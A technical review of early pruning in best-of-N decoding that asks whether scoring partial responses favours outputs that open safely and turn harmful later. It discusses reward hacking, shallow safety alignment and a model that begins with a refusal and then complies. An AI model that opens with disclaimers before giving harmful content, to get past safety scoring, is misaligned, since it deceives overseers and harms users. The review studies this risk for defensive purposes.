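# Early pruning by reward score: does it favour responses that are safe only at the start?

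## What early pruning is and what the worry is

Early pruning saves computation when a language model generates many candidate responses to one request. A second model scores the unfinished candidates, and the system stops generating those with low scores. It finishes the rest and returns the best one. The safety concern is that an early score reflects only the beginning of a response. If some responses start safely but turn harmful later, pruning may keep them and discard others.

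### How a language model generates text

A language model works in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and by the rough estimate in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and all the text so far, and the system picks one. The new token joins the text and the step repeats, until the model produces a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of many conditional probabilities, one for each token:

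p(response) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

At any point in this process, the tokens generated so far form a partial response, or prefix. These tokens stay fixed as the system adds more. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes this left-to-right design as the dominant one and notes that it makes earlier choices difficult to revisit. The same fifty opening tokens can still lead to many different continuations, some harmless and some not, because the system picks every later token anew.

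Some language models don't write from left to right. Text diffusion models such as DiffusionGemma start from a rough version of the whole text and can revise any token at each step, as *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) explains. Their unfinished responses are drafts of the whole text rather than beginnings, so the worry about safe openings would take a different form.

### Reward models and best-of-N

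A reward model is a model trained to score how good or safe a response is. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the usual training method. It starts from pairs of responses to the same request, with one response in each pair marked as the better. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the preferred response gets the higher score. In the most common version, the gap between two scores translates into a predicted probability that people would prefer response A to response B:

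P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal reward scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred over the other, and a response that scores two points higher has a predicted chance of about 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the gap between scores. A score of 3 therefore means little without the scores of other responses to the same request.

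The reward model normally scores a response at the last token, once the response is finished. This is the final score. Early pruning instead uses an early score, which is the score of a partial response. Lambert contrasts reward models with value functions, which developers train to predict the expected final result from any point in a response. An ordinary reward model has no such training, so when it produces an early score, it rates the unfinished text as if it were a complete answer rather than forecasting how the text will end.

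The simplest way to use a reward model at answering time is best-of-N, which generates N full responses, gives each a final score, and returns the one with the highest. It doesn't change the language model, and Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that a larger N raises the expected reward, with diminishing returns, but requires more generation for each extra response.

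Generating many candidate responses can take a lot of computation. OpenAI warns developers that requesting the best of three candidates through one of its older interfaces can use up to three times the token limit for a single response, even if the interface doesn't return all three. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, give 4 to 128 as the practical range for N, but add that N may need to be between 1,000 and 60,000 to compete with the best methods of further training. In their tests, one high-end graphics processor (GPU) could hold 120 responses at a time, and each doubling of N doubled the number of GPUs required.

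### What pruning saves

Nearly all of that effort goes into responses that are later discarded. Early pruning tries to identify these responses sooner. The system scores partial responses at one or more points during generation, called looks. At each look, it stops generating the responses with the lowest scores and uses the freed memory and time for the rest.

Sun and colleagues estimated the possible saving on one request. They generated 1,000 responses and scored each after 256 tokens, roughly 190 words. The response that eventually won had an early score of 2.92. Stopping every response with a lower early score would have kept the same winner and saved about 85.5% of the tokens. This figure is an ideal, because the winner's early score can't be known in advance. Their practical method, Speculative Rejection, drops low-scoring responses whenever memory runs short. On a single GPU, it reached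 a reward that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. On mathematics problems, *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports cutting computation by factors of up to 1.4 to 9 without losing accuracy.

Pruning can make a wrongful cut, which stops a response that would have ended well, or a wrongful pass, which keeps or accepts one that ends badly. The results above are mainly evidence about wrongful cuts, because the winner's reward or accuracy would have dropped if pruning had discarded too many good responses. They are much less informative about wrongful passes on safety, because the average reward can be high even when an occasional output is harmful.

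### Safe throughout, late failure, early failure

Suppose a user asks how to read a former partner's private messages. Three kinds of response matter here.

- A response that is safe throughout might decline, explain why, and go on to describe how to secure one's own accounts. It need not be a flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), on OpenAI's newer training approach, describes models that offer cautions, safe alternatives and whatever information stays within safety limits.
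- A late failure opens safely and becomes harmful later. It might begin with a firm warning that reading someone's messages without consent is illegal, then remark that it helps to understand how such intrusions happen, and end up giving a working method.
- An early failure is harmful from its opening. It agrees in the first sentence and starts on the instructions.

The example Sun and colleagues use to motivate their method contains only two of these. A user asks how to hack into a bank account. A response that begins by telling the user never to do this gets an early score of 2.92 and a final score of 8.19. Another, which begins by describing how hackers usually start, gets an early score of −1.88 and a final score of −0.50. The early scores rank the two responses correctly, so pruning the second loses nothing. But a late failure could open in almost the same words as the first response,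 and its early score would then be almost as high.

Some responses do fail late, starting safely and turning harmful further on. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba study of real-time harm detection, shows one from the open model Qwen3-8B. The response opens with a formal ethical disclaimer, moves on to a "hypothetical experiment", and then gives concrete technical procedures. The study's detector keeps the risk score between 0.24 and 0.48 during the disclaimer, and the score ends above 0.9. The first harmful word fell among the first ten words in only 1.25% of the study's samples, but the other 98.75% need not all be late failures, because a response that agrees at once to help may take that long to reach anything harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific case, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful data often began with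 a refusal and then complied.

How long an "opening" lasts is partly a matter of definition, but for pruning it depends on when the reward model scores the partial response. If the model scores each response once, at 256 tokens, the scored text includes harm that begins after 100 words but not harm that begins after 300. Whether a late failure can be detected may therefore depend on the pruning schedule.

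### Three questions in one

Whether early pruning "favours" late failures can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ.

The rate question is whether pruning raises the proportion of outputs that are late failures. The share question is whether late failures make up a larger part of the failures that remain. Pruning can lower the rate while raising the share, as an invented example shows. Suppose that of 100 responses to a risky request, 70 are safe throughout, 10 are late failures and 20 are early failures. Pruning once removes the 30 responses with the lowest early scores, which are all 20 early failures, 4 late failures and 6 safe responses. That leaves 64 safe responses and 6 late failures.

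| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a randomly chosen response is any kind of failure | 30% | 8.6% |
| Chance that it is a late failure (rate) | 10% | 8.6% |
| Late failures as a part of all failures (share) | 33% | 100% |

Here pruning makes the system safer and lowers the rate of late failures, but every remaining failure is a late one. If pruning had instead removed 10 safe responses and no late failures, the rate would have risen to 14.3% (10 of the 70 survivors). So the rate depends on how late failures score at the look compared with safe responses, while the share of failures that are late rises whenever pruning removes a larger fraction of early failures than of late ones. A rising share doesn't prove that the system is more dangerous, but it matters to anyone who checks outputs by reading their first lines.

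The table uses a random draw as the baseline for the rate question, but a developer deciding whether to prune would more likely compare pruning with full best-of-N, which gives every candidate a final score before choosing one.

Training on pruned outputs might also teach models to fail late. In rejection sampling, which Lambert calls one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, developers generate many responses, keep the ones that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the model on those. If pruning comes before that selection, any late failure that gets through both becomes an example for the model to imitate. Pruning is also used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the rewards of its own attempts. *ESPO* (2026) stops unpromising attempts early and reports that, on average, 2.7% of the attempts in each batch were stopped even though they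 could have reached a correct answer. That figure concerns correctness and doesn't show how the surviving attempts would respond to a harmful request.

### Grounds for worry and grounds for calm

The worry is that early pruning uses reward models to score partial responses, although developers normally train these models on full ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a response may continue in an unexpected way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of methods that use extra computing on each answer, accepts pruning as safe only when the check is sound, meaning that it never rejects a partial response that could still succeed. The review adds that learned reward models generally come with no such guarantee. Safety training may make the problem worse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue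 that this training mainly changes the first few output tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment. If so, a response is most likely to look safe at the start, whatever comes after. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also warns that picking the top scorer can worsen reward hacking, in which a response earns a high score through the reward model's errors instead of through real quality.

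One reason to worry less about early pruning is that the opening of a response carries a lot of information about the rest. Qi and colleagues took a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they forced its responses to begin with words of refusal, the harmful proportion fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. So a response that begins as a refusal usually remains one, even in a model that hasn't been trained to refuse. The harm detector in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) also needed only the first 18% of the tokens, on average, to perform about as well as detectors that read whole responses, but it was built for partial text, unlike ordinary reward models. The final score is another safeguard, because a good reward model should rank a response that turns harmful late below any safe response that survived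 pruning with it. The harmful response reaches the user only if the final score is wrong or pruning has already removed everything better.

All of this evidence is indirect. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve generating responses to a set of risky requests with and without pruning and marking where harm begins in each. Researchers have separately measured parts of the problem, such as how closely early scores track final ones and how often a safe opening is followed by harmful content, often on different models and for other purposes. Statistical theory can show what these measurements would imply together under stated assumptions, but whether a deployed system meets those assumptions has to be inferred.

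## How pruning methods score and cut partial responses

Pruning methods differ mainly in when they score partial responses and what score they use. Both choices affect how much of a late failure the system has scored before it decides whether to continue a response. Speculative Rejection (Sun et al., 2024) is useful to examine closely because its code is public and later researchers have used it as a baseline.

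### Speculative Rejection step by step

Speculative Rejection starts extra responses in GPU memory that Best-of-N would leave unused early on. While a language model writes, the GPU stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them, and these take up more memory as the responses get longer. Best-of-N needs enough memory for all N responses at full length, so much of it is unused at the start.

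1. The system picks a starting batch that would be far too large to finish. Sun and colleagues give 5,000 responses as an example.
2. All the responses grow in parallel until the GPU is about to run out of memory. This is when a look happens.
3. The reward model scores every response as it stands. An unfinished response gets an early score, and a finished one gets its final score.
4. The system stops the lowest-scoring fraction of responses, and the others continue until memory runs short again.
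5. When no unfinished responses remain, the system returns the finished response with the highest final score.

The fraction in step 4 is the rejection rate, written α. If b responses take part in a look, the cutoff is a quantile of their scores:

cutoff = q_α(score 1, score 2, …, score b)

Here the cutoff q_α is the value that a fraction α of the scores fall below, and a response continues if its score is at or above it. With α = 0.5 the cutoff is the median, and with α = 0 no response stops early, which gives ordinary best-of-N. Because the cutoff depends on the other scores rather than a fixed standard of safety, the least bad openings continue even if all of them are bad.

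The table shows a small run with invented scores: eight responses to a risky request, with α = 0.5.

| Response | First look | Second look | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long safe answer | 2.9 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Short refusal | 5.0 (finished) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Late failure | 2.7 | 4.6, stopped | |
| Another long safe answer | 1.6 | 4.1, stopped | |
| Safe answer with a clumsy start | 0.9, stopped | | |
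| Three early failures | −0.6, −1.2 and −1.9, stopped | | |

The median score at the first check is 1.25, so the system stops four responses. At the second check the median is 4.8, and it stops two more. The long safe answer then wins with a score of 8.2, and the system has finished only two of the eight responses. It may have been wrong to cut the answer with the clumsy start, but there is no final score to show this because that answer was never finished.

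### Memory sets the timing

The timing of a look depends on how many responses are sharing the memory, not on the text of any response. Suppose a GPU has room for 120 responses of 2,048 tokens each, or roughly 246,000 tokens. (Sun and colleagues could fit a batch of 120 on one GPU, and 2,048 is the default length limit in their code.) If the system starts 1,000 responses and none finishes early, memory runs out after about 246 tokens per response. If it starts 5,000, memory runs out after about 49 tokens per response, or some 37 words. With a larger starting batch, the first look therefore comes sooner and the system makes its first cuts on less text.

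The rejection rate, α, determines how much of the cutting happens in the first scoring round. With 1,000 responses and α = 0.9, the system stops 900 of them based on their first 246 tokens, and the remaining 100 have enough memory to finish without being scored for rejection again. With α = 0.5, it stops 500 and makes further cuts at about 490, 980 and 1,970 tokens. With α = 0.1, it stops only 100 in the first round but has about 20 rounds in all. A response that turns harmful at token 600 would face no later cuts in the first case, two in the second and more than ten in the third. Sun and colleagues discuss the choice of α only in terms of reward and speed, saying that a low rejection rate gives a higher final reward but slightly slower generation.

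Speculative Rejection performed well in 2024 on the measures chosen for its evaluation. Besides reward, the evaluation used GPT-4-Turbo to compare outputs with those of best-of-120. Averaged over three language models, Speculative Rejection's output was preferred to best-of-120's 66% of the time, and best-of-3,840's output was preferred 63% of the time. The gains were smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, because its responses were shorter and went through fewer rounds of scoring and pruning.

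The test requests came from AlpacaFarm, a set of mostly ordinary instructions, and the results include no measure of harm. The released code also contains a second set of 100 requests, which mixes everyday questions with ones about embezzling money and hiding a body, and includes the bank-hacking request. This second set would be a good starting point for a safety test.

### Finished responses compete with unfinished ones

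Step 3 ranks finished responses by their final scores alongside unfinished responses ranked by their early scores. In the bank-hacking example, the safe response scored 2.92 when unfinished and 8.19 when finished. If one copy of it had ended and another was still in progress when responses were scored, the finished copy would have led by 5.27 points. That gap is larger than the 4.80 points between the safe opening and the harmful one, which scored −1.88.

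Sun and colleagues' released code makes the advantage last. Its main file sorts finished and unfinished responses together and keeps the top fraction. A finished response that survives has the same score at every later look and keeps its place as long as it ranks high enough. If finished responses fill all the places, the system stops all the unfinished ones and generation ends. In the invented run, the short refusal kept its place at the second look with a score of 5.0, while the late failure scored 4.6 and was cut. If the refusal had still been unfinished and had scored below 4.6, the late failure would have reached the final choice.

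One likely reason for the gap is that, for the reward models in the main tests, the code formats each partial response as a complete assistant turn. Nothing in the input shows that more text is coming, so the reward model may score a response that breaks off mid-sentence as a poor answer. But a response's score can also rise because the rest of it is good. The harmful response in the same example gained only 1.38 points when completed, from −1.88 to −0.50, so there is no fixed bonus for finishing.

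This suggests that short refusals may have an advantage under Speculative Rejection. The paper and the code show that finished responses compete with partial ones, but the advantage is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured it. One could test it simply by rescoring finished refusals without their last sentence, then counting how many places finished responses take at each pruning step.

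If finished responses do have this advantage, it should make pruning less likely to favour late failures. A late failure needs room for a safe opening and a harmful continuation, so it will usually be unfinished when responses are first scored, while a short refusal has ended and can't turn harmful. On a risky request, enough short refusals could push out most of the late failures. They would also push out long, helpful, safe answers, and on a harmless request the same advantage could favour brief replies over better ones. The protection would be weaker for models trained to offer safe alternatives at length, because few of their responses would end that early. A short harmful reply would also benefit from finishing, although in the example the finished harmful response still scored below the unfinished safe one.

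### More openings put more pressure on the scorer

Pruning lets a system consider far more candidates than it has the compute to finish. The effective N is the N at which full best-of-N would reach the same reward. In Sun and colleagues' tests, pruning matched the reward of full best-of-N on 16 to 32 GPUs. At 120 full responses per GPU, that is an effective N of about 1,920 to 3,840. This was for one pairing of language model and reward model, and other pairings gave different results.

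The effective N should not exceed the number of responses started, because the survivors are a subset of the candidates that full best-of-N would rank. However, the code's faster engine limits the starting batch to 1,000, which is too few for an effective N of 1,920. The published runs may have used other settings, or the two systems may have differed in some other way.

A higher effective N makes errors in the reward model matter more. Suppose all the responses to a request were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed random error. The highest-scoring of 120 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest-scoring of 3,840 about 3.6, with the difference due entirely to error. In practice responses do differ in quality, so a larger N usually finds better ones, but it also makes it more likely that a response is selected because of an unusual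 error in its score.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that incorrect responses can dominate the very highest scores, which can make this worse. The study scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. In an invented example, correct responses average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A correct response is then twice as likely to score above 1 (50% against 25%), but an incorrect response is almost three times as likely to score above 4 (0.38% against 0.13%). As N grows, the winner is more likely to come from that higher range.

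The study concerns correct and incorrect answers, and nobody has shown that late failures have the same wide spread of scores. Full best-of-N with thousands of candidates would select just as strongly on the final score. Pruning makes it practical to sample that many candidates, and it adds an earlier round of selection in which the reward model ranks thousands of openings that it wasn't trained to judge.

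### Cutting in the middle of a reasoning step

In mathematics, a system can check a solution step by step, using a process reward model trained to score individual steps of reasoning. Beam search keeps several partial solutions, called beams, and extends each by one step. It then uses the scores to select the best beams and branches from those.

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* moves the check inside the step. With 16 beams, the procedure is as follows:

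1. The language model writes the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of the next step in all 16 beams.
2. The process reward model scores these unfinished steps, and the system keeps the best four beams.
3. The language model completes the step in those four only.
4. Each of the four branches into four new beams, which makes 16 again, and the process repeats until the solution is complete.

The saving comes from the 12 steps that the model never completes. The reported factors of 1.4 to 9 came with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one gave 1.5 to 4. The study's accuracy results are more mixed than its summary suggests. On SAT mathematics problems with four beams and the larger scorer, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 37.1% correct to 30.8% when the check came after 32 tokens, and to 34.6% when it came after 128. With 64 beams, the loss at 32 tokens was only one point.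 Qwen2.5-3B improved from 37.9% to 47.1% with four beams and a check after 128 tokens. The study's explanation is that Qwen writes longer, more exploratory solutions, so stopping weak ones makes room for others.

Waiting longer before a cut didn't always help. With the smaller scorer and four beams, Llama did worse with a check after 128 tokens (32.2%) than after 64 (38.5%). So the number of tokens alone isn't enough to determine the safest point for a cut.

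For late failures, the timing of checks matters more than these scores. Beam search with early rejection checks every step, so unlike a single early check, it would have further chances to catch a response that turned harmful in its fifth step, provided the scorer recognised the harm. But the process reward models in the study rate mathematical reasoning, and all its tests were in mathematics. The study warns that the method may fail where quality emerges late or fluctuates, as in creative writing. This warning concerns wrongful cuts, such as rejecting a response that starts slowly but ends well, whereas a late failure starts well and ends badly.

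### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Since 2024, much of the work on pruning has moved to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Many newer methods also don't use a reward model. Sun and colleagues had already tried this by scoring responses with the language model's own average token probability. Their method was on average about 40 times faster than best-of-3,840 and produced more probable outputs.

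*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) uses a similar signal. It first generates a few complete chains of reasoning and uses their confidence levels to set a threshold. It then stops any new chain as soon as the model's confidence over a recent group of tokens falls below that threshold, and takes a confidence-weighted vote among the remaining answers. It doesn't reject a fixed fraction of chains, and it checks confidence throughout generation. But confidence doesn't measure safety, since a model could write a harmful procedure confidently, and a drop in confidence could just as well come from a careful refusal.

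*Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of pruning signal under the same conditions. For each problem, the researchers started 64 chains of reasoning, evaluated them once at 2,048 tokens and kept eight. Random pruning would leave the average accuracy unchanged, so a useful signal has to raise it. Separate trained judges, the signals closest to reward models, sometimes lowered it. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the chains that the judge kept were less accurate than the full set on three of four mathematics contests, with the largest drop from 48.1% to 45.4%.

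The paper's own method, STOP, did better. It adds a small trained component that uses the language model's internal state at the point of scoring to estimate how likely the chain is to succeed. To produce the training labels, STOP generates many continuations of the same opening (32, for example) and counts how many reach the right answer. With GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the kept chains were right 75.4% of the time, against 71.0% without pruning, and the system generated 72% fewer tokens. STOP is therefore close to a value function, since it is trained to predict how the text will end.

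Bi and colleagues justify early pruning by arguing that chains which start with an error rarely recover. That supports cutting those chains, but it doesn't show that a chain with a good start will end well. The timing of the score also raises a problem for safety. GPT-OSS-20B chains on the 2024 AIME averaged about 9,300 tokens, so scoring at 2,048 tokens happens less than a quarter of the way through, probably while the model is still reasoning and before it starts the answer a user would read. If risky requests were pruned on the same schedule, the score might contain no information about the answer's wording.

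Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, criticise Speculative Rejection for permanently discarding candidates that start with low rewards, and propose rewriting the weak part of a response instead. They too are concerned about wrongful cuts, and they test for accuracy and general answer quality.

There is little evidence that early pruning is used outside research. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* was written mostly by people who worked at Amazon or did the research there. HP's research group in Brazil contributed to *Enhancing Best-of-N Decoding by Speculative Rejection and Self-Certainty* (Gouvêa Junior, Garcia and colleagues), which combines Speculative Rejection with a measure of the model's own certainty. These papers show commercial interest, but neither identifies a product that prunes responses in this way. Bi and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that widespread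 adoption was being held back because researchers had not verified that pruning works across model sizes and computing budgets, and because developers had no tested guidance on how to configure it. AI companies rarely publish how they generate and select answers, so some may use early pruning without saying so.

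## How well an early score predicts the final one

Pruning by reward score saves computation safely only if early scores predict final ones. Researchers usually measure this with two coefficients. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely a plot of early against final scores follows a straight line. Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the fraction of response pairs that the two scores rank in the same order, minus the fraction that they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means that early and final scores agree on 71% of pairs, and a tau of 0 means that they agree on 50%, as expected by chance. Tau is more relevant to pruning, which uses only the ranking.

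In an appendix, Sun and colleagues calculated both coefficients separately for each of 100 requests from AlpacaFarm, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reward model based on Mistral-7B. They report a positive relationship between early and final scores. Pooling the requests could have made early scores look more useful than they are for choosing between answers to the same request, because some requests get higher scores than others whatever the answer. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation to vary from request to request, so it could be quite different on risky ones.

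### High correlations in mathematics and dialogue

The highest correlations between early and final scores come from mathematics. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* scored unfinished reasoning steps at lengths from 8 to 512 tokens and compared each early score with the score of the completed step. The correlation was above 0.78 at 32 tokens and above 0.9 at 64, then levelled off. When two process reward models scored steps at the halfway point, a straight-line fit explained 63% of the variation in final scores for one and 72% for the other, equivalent to correlations of about 0.79 and 0.85.

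The "final" score in these tests belongs to a single step, so the correlations wouldn't show whether a high-scoring step was part of a solution that went wrong later. Pruning could also reduce accuracy even when the correlations were high. With four beams, a check at 32 tokens cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 46.2% to 39.6%, much like its loss on the SAT problems.

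Correlations can also be high in dialogue. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a test on 50 requests from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people marked the more helpful or harmless of two replies. Llama-3.1-8B generated the responses in blocks of tokens, and an ordinary reward model scored the partial responses. The Pearson correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third, and Kendall's tau rose from 0.42 to 0.84. These tau values mean that the partial and final scores ranked 71% of pairs of responses the same way after the first block and 92% after the third. The first block's score was already informative, but pruning at that point would have put more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order.

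### How much the first reasoning step decides

Correlations between two scores from the same reward model can mislead, because both scores can share the same mistake. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* by checking answers against known solutions. They took questions from the AIME mathematics contest and sampled 64 chains of reasoning for each from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They kept the 38 questions that the model solved in some chains but not all. They then cut each chain after its first step and made the model answer immediately, to see whether that step already led to the right answer.

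When it did, the full chain ended correctly 79.7% of the time. When it didn't, the figure was 39.7%. The correlation between being right after one step and being right at the end was 0.60. Some of that comes from differences between questions, because on an easy question both answers tend to be right. But the gap remained when the researchers grouped questions by difficulty:

| How often the model solves the question | Final accuracy after a correct first step | Final accuracy after an incorrect first step |
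|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | 56.7% | 14.0% |
| 33% to 67% | 80.2% | 43.9% |
| Over 67% | 97.2% | 63.9% |

To test whether the first step causes the outcome, the researchers gave models a correct line of reasoning as their first step, then repeated the test with the answer in that reasoning changed by 1 or 10. This change cut the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5%. Larger models recovered more often. A 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 100% to 85.8%, and that of Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, from 100% to 78.7%.

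These results are good evidence for pruning, since chains that start badly often end badly. But about one chain in five went wrong after a correct first step, and on the hardest questions more than two in five did. These chains are the mathematical counterpart of responses that are safe only at the start, although making an error while trying to solve a problem is different from drifting from a warning into harmful instructions. If larger models are better at recovering from bad starts, early pruning may also discard more responses that would have ended well as models improve.

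### Why agreement was only 57% to 60% in another test

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, found much weaker agreement. They took labelled pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, cut both responses to the same length, and checked whether a reward model gave the higher score to the opening of the preferred response. It did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

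| Source | Text | Early measurement | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* | One step of a mathematical solution | Score at 32 and 64 tokens | Score of the finished step | Correlation above 0.78 and 0.9 |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* | Dialogue responses sampled from a model | Score after the first and third blocks | Final score | Correlation of 0.51 and 0.97 |
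| Liao and colleagues | Whole mathematical solutions | Answer after the first step | Correctness of the final answer | Correlation of 0.60 |
| Xie and colleagues | Labelled pairs of dialogue responses | Score at 5 and 50 tokens | Preference label for the full responses | 57% and 60% agreement |

The subject matter explains some of the difference. The opening of a mathematical step may already contain the calculation that makes it right or wrong, while two dialogue responses can begin with the same polite phrases. Length also matters, because 32 tokens can be a large part of one reasoning step but only the introduction to a whole response. At 5 tokens, some pairs may be identical and so have tied scores, which Xie and colleagues' test counts as failures because it requires a strictly higher score.

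But *Adaptive Blockwise Search* also used HH-RLHF, with a reward model from a family that Xie and colleagues tested, so the subject can't be the whole explanation. The standard of comparison also differs. A correlation measures how well early scores match the reward model's own final score, whether or not that score is right, whereas Xie and colleagues compared early scores with the preference labels. If the reward model disagrees with the label even when it scores both full responses, the early score will probably disagree too, and this counts as an error in their test. The labelled pairs may also be harder to separate than samples from a model, because both responses can be reasonable and the labeller's preference can be slight.

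Xie and colleagues then trained reward models on partial responses, giving each opening the label of the full response it came from. Even with this training, agreement at 50 tokens reached only about 65%. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the first 50 tokens often don't contain whatever made one response better.

In another test, they asked stronger language models, in place of human judges, which of two partial responses was better. At every length, reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time. But at 50 tokens, the judges preferred the opening of the eventual winner in fewer than 65% of pairs. An early score therefore seems to rate the text so far fairly well but to predict less reliably how the response will turn out. When a response becomes unsafe only later, its opening may be as safe as its high score suggests.

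No scorer can read text that doesn't exist yet. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the ideal early score for a reasoning problem as a probability:

ideal early score = P(final answer is correct, given the problem and the steps so far)

For safety, this early score would be the probability that a response with a given opening ends safely. If 95% of responses with a certain opening end safely, all of them should get an early score of 0.95, including the 5% that turn harmful. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example with a model trained to score partial text. When the question asks for the capital of Italy, "Rome" scores well, and the score falls only when the response continues with "GA", which makes it a city in the US state of Georgia.

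### What training on full responses leaves undetermined

Standard reward-model training compares only the scores of full responses and sets no target for partial ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) state as a theorem in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained on full responses may therefore give a partial response any score.

Their proof treats the score of a response as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training determines the total, but many different contributions add up to the same total. Here are three possibilities for an invented response with four tokens and a final score of 6:

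| Contributions of the four tokens | Early score after two tokens | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5, 4, −1, −2 | 9 | 6 |

Training on full responses gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Rashid and colleagues use a case like the second row, in which every partial response scores zero and the last token adds the whole reward. Pruning with such a model would be random. With contributions like those in the third row, the early score would be too high, and pruning could keep the response over a better one.

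They also ran a small check in which two people judged which summary in each pair of human-written summaries looked more promising, and compared these choices with the reward model's scores. Agreement was 80% for full summaries, but 50%, 43% and 50% when the summaries were cut to a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. These figures are very uncertain because there were only ten pairs at each length, and fewer after removing ties. Random choices would agree on eight or more of ten pairs about 5% of the time.

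The theorem covers every scoring rule that training allows, including some that real reward models may never learn. A real reward model applies the same learned computation to short and long texts. Its training data also contains short complete responses, and a two-sentence refusal can look much like the opening of a longer one. It's therefore reasonable to expect some of what the model learns to carry over to partial responses. The positive correlations found by Sun and colleagues, and the 0.51 after one block in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, show that it does, since arbitrary early scores would have given correlations near zero.

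Still, an early score is not guaranteed to predict the final one for any particular kind of opening. Developers who want to rely on early scores for safety need to test them on risky requests, because good results on ordinary dialogue or mathematics may not transfer.

### The square-root rule

A simple model shows how fast early scores might become reliable. Suppose each token adds an independent random amount to the score, always with the same variance s², so that the score moves like a random walk. After t tokens of a response that will have L tokens in total:

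early score = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_t

final score = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_L

The later tokens are independent of the earlier ones, so the two scores vary together only through the t tokens they share. Their covariance is therefore the variance of the early score, ts². Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

correlation = ts² / (√(ts²) × √(Ls²)) = √(t/L)

The correlation is the square root of the fraction generated. The last column below adds the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution.

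| Fraction generated | Correlation with final score | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 43% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 40% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 25% |
| 64% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 81% | 0.90 | 14% |

Under this model, early pruning saves computation but misranks many responses. If Speculative Rejection first scored 1,000-token responses after 49 tokens, the correlation between early and final scores would be only 0.22. Reaching a correlation of 0.8 would require generating 64% of each response, so stopping one then would save at most 36% of its tokens.

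*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* gives this derivation and reports that its measurements follow the same trend. If so, a correlation of 0.78 at 32 tokens implies a typical step of about 53 tokens. The "early" score would then come more than halfway through the step, whereas 32 tokens is only a small fraction of a long response.

In real responses, the opening affects what follows, so they don't behave exactly like random walks. If a quarter of the response has been generated and its score has a correlation of 0.3 with the score added by the rest, the early score's correlation with the final score rises from 0.50 to 0.68. If better openings tend to have worse continuations, with a correlation of −0.3, it falls to 0.28. The earlier finding that responses forced to begin with a refusal usually stay safe suggests that the correlation between the opening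 and the rest is generally positive on harmful requests.

A strong overall correlation can hide a small group of exceptions. Suppose early and final scores have a correlation of 0.90, and one response in every 100 is then replaced with a late failure, which has an early score one standard deviation above average and a final score two standard deviations below. The correlation falls only to 0.86, but pruning at the median early score would still keep every late failure.

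### The bound on cutting the best response

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* also includes a mathematical bound on one kind of wrongful cut, in which pruning discards the response that would have had the highest final score:

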